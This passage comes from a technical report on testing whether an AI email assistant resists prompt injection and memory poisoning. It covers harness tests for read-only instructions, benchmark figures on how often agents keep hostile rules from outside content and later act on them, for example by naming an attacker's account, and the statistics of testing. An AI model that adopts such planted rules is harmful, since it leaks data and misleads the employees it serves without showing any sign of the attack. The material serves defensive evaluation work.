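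The company could use a looser version that lets a tainted session email addresses on the company list but requires the employee's approval for any others. Dana would get her invoice without delay. Piet and colleagues didn't test this version. Like the Progent policy described earlier, it could let an invoice go to the wrong colleague.

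## Testing whether an implementation resists injection

Nobody has published a test of the looser sending rule, so a company that adopted it would have to test it itself. Some of the tests are ordinary software checks that pass or fail. The others measure how a model behaves, and a clean result on those can be much weaker evidence than it seems.

### Tests that pass or fail

The tester should first try to change the read-only instructions by making the tool calls directly, as a fully compromised model would, instead of trying to persuade a real model to make them. If a real model refused, the test could miss a flaw in the harness.

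| Route | What to try | Correct outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Memory tool | Replace the invoice rule, first by its own path, then through a link or `..` | The harness refuses |
| File tool | Create a new instruction file in a subdirectory | The harness refuses |
| Shell | Overwrite, rename or delete the rule, or change its permissions | The operating system refuses |
| Summariser | Put an altered rule in the conversation, then force a compaction | The next context has the original rule among its instructions |
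| Import | Edit a file that the instruction file imports | The harness refuses |
| Approval | Edit a proposal after the administrator has approved it | The harness won't install it |

The tester compares hashes from before and after each attempt:

```
def snapshot():
    # read-only items, plus instruction files anywhere the harness looks
    files = {path: sha256(read(path)) for path in protected_files()}
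    return files, sha256(instructions_for_new_session())

def test_read_only_part():
    for attempt in ATTEMPTS:               # every route and operation
        restore_clean_copy()
        before = snapshot()
        attempt.run(writer="agent")
        assert snapshot() == before, attempt.name
        assert not file_log.protected_writes(), attempt.name
```

The snapshot lists and hashes the files, so a new instruction file counts as a change. It also covers the instructions the harness assembles for the next session, which Unit 42's attack on Amazon Bedrock changed without touching a protected file. The last line catches an attempt that changes the rule and then restores it.

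This test needs two controls. An update by the developer should change the hash, and the assistant should still be able to save a note. Without the first control, a script that hashed the wrong directory would always pass. A single failure shows a bug, however rarely a model would trigger it, but a pass covers only the routes tested.

The tester then checks the action records by generating thousands of email bodies full of quotation marks, backslashes, line breaks, closing tags and the names of reserved tokens. Each body goes into a record, which passes through every step from storage to the model's input. A parser should then recover every field unchanged. Testing only the serialiser would miss a value that a later step encodes a second time. For native messages, the tester also counts the reserved tokens in the final sequence. This count shouldn't depend on what the email contains.

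Even ordinary text can break an implementation that doesn't escape it. *QuoteBench* (2026) replayed six models' answers to 56 tasks through a JSON step. With a proper serialiser, every answer that had passed still passed. When the researchers pasted the answers into a JSON string without escaping, GPT-5.6-sol's passes fell from 53 to 21, and the other five models each lost more than half of theirs too.

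### Exposure, retention and adoption

Behaviour tests should follow a hostile rule from the moment the agent reads it until the agent acts on it. *MemHarmBench* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) does this in two sessions. In the first, the agent processes business records while an outsider's rule is present, for example that future summaries of a certain expense report should name a different account. The evaluators then check whether the rule is in memory. If it isn't, the agent gets one follow-up message and they check again.

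If the agent has kept the rule, the researchers remove the original text and start a new session with a normal task, such as summarising that expense report. The task doesn't contain the attacker's account number or ask the agent to consult its memory. They record whether the agent adopted the attacker's choice, whether it otherwise completed the task, and whether it did anything odd, such as looping.

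The benchmark has 288 cases, which come from 24 attack templates in 12 settings. In 96 of them, the rule arrives as an instruction from a low-privilege collaborator. In the other 192, it is in outside content such as a spreadsheet or web page. The researchers ran OpenClaw and Claude Code with the same two models, three times per case. These are the results for outside content:

| Agent and model | Exposures | Kept the rule | Later adopted it | Adopted, as a share of kept | Adopted, as a share of exposures |
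|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw, GPT-5 | 576 | 480 | 360 | 75.0% | 62.5% |
| OpenClaw, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 576 | 432 | 330 | 76.4% | 57.3% |
| Claude Code, GPT-5 | 576 | 528 | 330 | 62.5% | 57.3% |
| Claude Code, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 576 | 480 | 285 | 59.4% | 49.5% |

The two middle rows have the same overall rate, 57.3%. But Claude Code with GPT-5 kept 92% of the hostile rules and adopted fewer than two-thirds of those it kept, while OpenClaw with Gemini kept 75% and adopted more than three-quarters of them. A developer who saw only the overall rate couldn't tell whether to work on what the agent saves or on how it uses its memories.

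Dash and colleagues' results show the same thing within one agent. On OpenClaw, instructions that waited for the user to say something like "yes" got into memory 67.89% of the time, but only 13.79% of those saved influenced a later session. Direct commands to remember something got in 18.25% of the time, and 44.23% of those saved influenced a later session. Overall, the two attacks succeeded about equally often, at 9.4% and 8.1%.

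The first attack leaves many hostile notes that have no immediate effect but may take effect when something else changes. On HERMES, which loads its memories into every session, 92.76% of the notes saved from that attack influenced the next session.

MemHarmBench's rates are too high to use as an estimate for ordinary email because the first task explicitly asks the agent to adopt a workflow convention, and an agent that doesn't save it gets a second chance. GPT-5 also judged all the results, including its own. The benchmark is better for comparing versions of one assistant than for predicting how often a stranger would succeed.

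Watching for strange behaviour could miss many attacks. In an average of 55.71% of the cases where the agent had kept the rule, it completed the work with the attacker's choice included and showed no anomaly along the way. An employee who received such a summary would notice the problem only if they knew the right account number.

A test needs runs without an attack to measure how often agents make the attacker's choice anyway. In a follow-up experiment with web page images, agents that saw a clean page did so 2.5% of the time. The follow-up experiments also found that 6 of 114 agents adopted the attacker's choice although the evaluators had found no complete hostile rule in memory. Some of these cases may also have occurred without an attack, but they are a reason to run the second session whatever the memory check finds.

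Wang and colleagues also put unrelated sessions between the exposure and the final task, but the delay reduced adoption of the rule only slightly. With GPT-5 in Claude Code, 42 of 120 agents adopted the rule with no sessions in between, and 36 did with four.

### Multiplying the stages

Suppose the company measures its own assistant and finds that a stranger's email produces a hostile note 10% of the time. A later session retrieves the note 50% of the time, and the assistant then obeys it 60% of the time. (These numbers are invented.) The chance that one email succeeds is

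$$0.10 \times 0.50 \times 0.60 = 0.03$$

or 3%. If the stranger sends 50 emails, the chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1 - (1 - 0.03)^{50} \approx 0.78$$

The first calculation works even if the stages aren't independent, as long as each rate counts only the attempts that got through the previous stage. But averaging each stage's rate across attacks before multiplying can give the wrong result. For the two OpenClaw attacks above, multiplying the average saving rate by the average influence rate gives 12.5%. The true average is 8.7%, because the attack that got into memory more often had an effect less often once there.

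The second calculation assumes that the emails succeed or fail independently and that each has the same 3% chance. If the model responds to a given email in the same way every time, sending it 50 times is no better than sending it once. If the stranger can see which emails work and revise the others, his chance of success will probably be higher than 78%.

It also gives each note only one chance. If an agent has an independent 30% chance of retrieving and obeying a saved note in each of ten later sessions, it will obey the note at least once about 97% of the time. One email would then succeed 9.7% of the time, and nearly all of the remaining protection would come from keeping the note out of memory.

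Attack success rates also change as memory fills up. In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) attacked a medical records agent that ran on GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model. The attack succeeded 62% of the time when memory started empty and about 7% when it already held six harmless records. Having the agent retrieve ten memories instead of three brought the rate back up to 38%. A company should therefore test with a memory about as full as the one its employees will have, and repeat the test if it changes the number of memories the agent retrieves.

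### What no successes can show

Suppose the company runs 100 attacks and none succeeds. If the true success rate were p, the chance of that result would be $(1-p)^{100}$. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1 - p)^{100} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/100} \approx 0.030$$

So if no injection succeeds in 100 trials, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3%. That is the rate in the invented example, where 50 emails would probably be enough for an injection to succeed. After n trials without a success, the upper limit on the rate is roughly 3/n, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials.

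The 3,000 trials have to be independent, which makes them harder to get than 3,000 runs. In MemHarmBench, each combination of agent and model kept the same number of outside rules in all three repetitions. The repetitions therefore seem to have added little information about retention, and the 576 exposures may provide little more than the 192 different cases behind them. If the company ran ten different emails ten times each, and every email always gave the same result, it would effectively have ten trials and an upper limit of 26%. The company would learn more by testing new wordings and goals than by adding runs.

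The limit also applies only to attacks like the ones in the test. It would be valid if the stranger picked his email at random from the same pool, but he will look for one that works.

A zero can also come from a test that never gave the attack a chance. Leong reports three examples:

| Result | What had happened | What would have caught it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 leaked the email in 0 of 40 runs | The user asked only for a draft, and the model sent no email to anyone | A task that requires sending |
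| GPT-5.1 leaked it in 0 of 10 runs | A bug made the memory tool discard the text of the rule | Reading a saved note back and comparing it |
| 21 models leaked it in 0 of 210 runs | The document collection was empty, so no model ever read the attack | Checking that the hostile document was in the context |

When Leong gave GPT-5.4 the content of the email and asked the model to send it, the model leaked the content in 20 of 20 runs. With the bug fixed, GPT-5.1 leaked it in 10 of 10. For the email assistant, the simplest precaution is to include a legitimate request in every attack run, such as sending Dana her invoice. If the assistant doesn't send Dana's invoice either, its failure to send one to the stranger is little evidence that it resists injection.

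A defence can also keep every poisoned entry out of memory by stopping the assistant from remembering anything. In one test by Sunil and colleagues, a filter rejected all 23 entries that reached it, including harmless ones. The same filter with Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted 82 entries, and 54 of those were malicious. It gave every one of them a perfect trust score.

### An experiment on format and division

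None of these tests would tell the company how much protection comes from structured records and how much from divided memory. To separate them, researchers would have to vary one at a time:

| What varies | Versions | What has to stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Format of the history | Prose, JSON records, native messages | The facts, the hostile text and its position |
| Memory | Undivided, divided | The text that the model reads at the start |
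| Attack | Fixed, adaptive | The attacker's goals and number of tries |

That makes 12 combinations. The last column is hard to satisfy because a natural prose history contains less information than the JSON, so comparing them would partly measure that difference. To avoid this, the researchers should generate the prose from the records, with a sentence for each field. For the adaptive attacks, the attacker should know the format and tune the attack to each combination separately.

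Any scanner must be off or receive the same text in every version, because formatting affects scanners as well as models. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) found that removing the field names from YAML data cut one scanner's false alarms from 20.0% to 6.7%. Telling another scanner that its input was a tool result cut false alarms on one set of harmless outputs from 85.6% to 4.4%.

The researchers should count separately how often the attacker changes the rule, plants a note, gets an invoice or makes the assistant name the wrong sender. Dividing memory should reduce the first to zero in every format, and the hash tests will already have checked that. The open question is whether it affects the other three. Let $a_{f,m}$ be the success rate for one of these goals with format f and memory m. Then

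$$(a_{\text{prose, undivided}} - a_{\text{JSON, undivided}}) - (a_{\text{prose, divided}} - a_{\text{JSON, divided}})$$

shows whether JSON helps more, in percentage points, when memory is undivided. If the result is near zero, each technique contributes about the same with or without the other.

They also have to measure utility in all 12 combinations, because a model may be worse at working in one of the formats. An agent that can't do its own task may also be unable to do the attacker's, which would make that format look like a good defence. In an extreme case from *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (2026), Qwen3.5-35B-A3B completed 4.33% of tasks when the whole interaction was in JSON, 27.00% in XML and 33.00% in a mixture of Markdown and XML. This was a base model with no training in any tool-use format, so the differences should be much smaller in a finished product.

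No published experiment appears to have this design. The closest is a comparison in *ToolHazard* (Mou, Yang and colleagues, 2026), in which agents received the same tool results as free text, JSON and YAML. Attacks succeeded substantially more often with free text. This is the most direct evidence so far that structure helps, and it fits the researchers' guess that free text gives a model no clear boundary between content and instructions. But the attacks were fixed, and the experiment didn't include native messages or divided memory. An attacker who tailored the text to JSON might reduce or eliminate the difference.

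Mou and colleagues also found that hostile text worked better in the last field of a tool result than in earlier ones, so tests have to keep its position the same. This may also be a reason to put the `result` field before the harness's own fields in an action record, though nobody seems to have tested that.

The choice of fixed attacks could leave an experiment unable to detect a difference between formats. In ToolHazard, an older style of attack succeeded against GPT-5 1.18% of the time, while a newer one, aimed at its choice of tools, succeeded 59.14% of the time. If JSON halved both rates, researchers would need about 3,900 independent attempts per format with the older attack to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect, but only about 40 with the newer one. A model like GPT-5.2 already resists nearly all of AgentDojo's fixed injections, so even a perfect format could prevent very few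 more, and a finding of no difference would be little evidence about whether the format helps.

Leong left models with a zero baseline out of the comparison of defences for this reason. Researchers could pilot attacks on the undefended version and keep those that sometimes work, as long as they measure the baseline again afterwards. The OpenClaw test of JSON summaries didn't repeat that measurement. Researchers should also avoid attacks that always work, because a format's small benefit may not show up against those either.

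Detecting small effects takes large samples, even with well-chosen attacks. Telling a 10% success rate from a 5% one takes about 430 independent attempts per combination, or about 5,200 for all 12. With 40 runs per condition, as in Leong's main experiment, the chance of detecting a difference between 0% and 10% was only 21%. Using the same attacks in every combination would reduce the number of attempts needed, because researchers could compare the results attack by attack.
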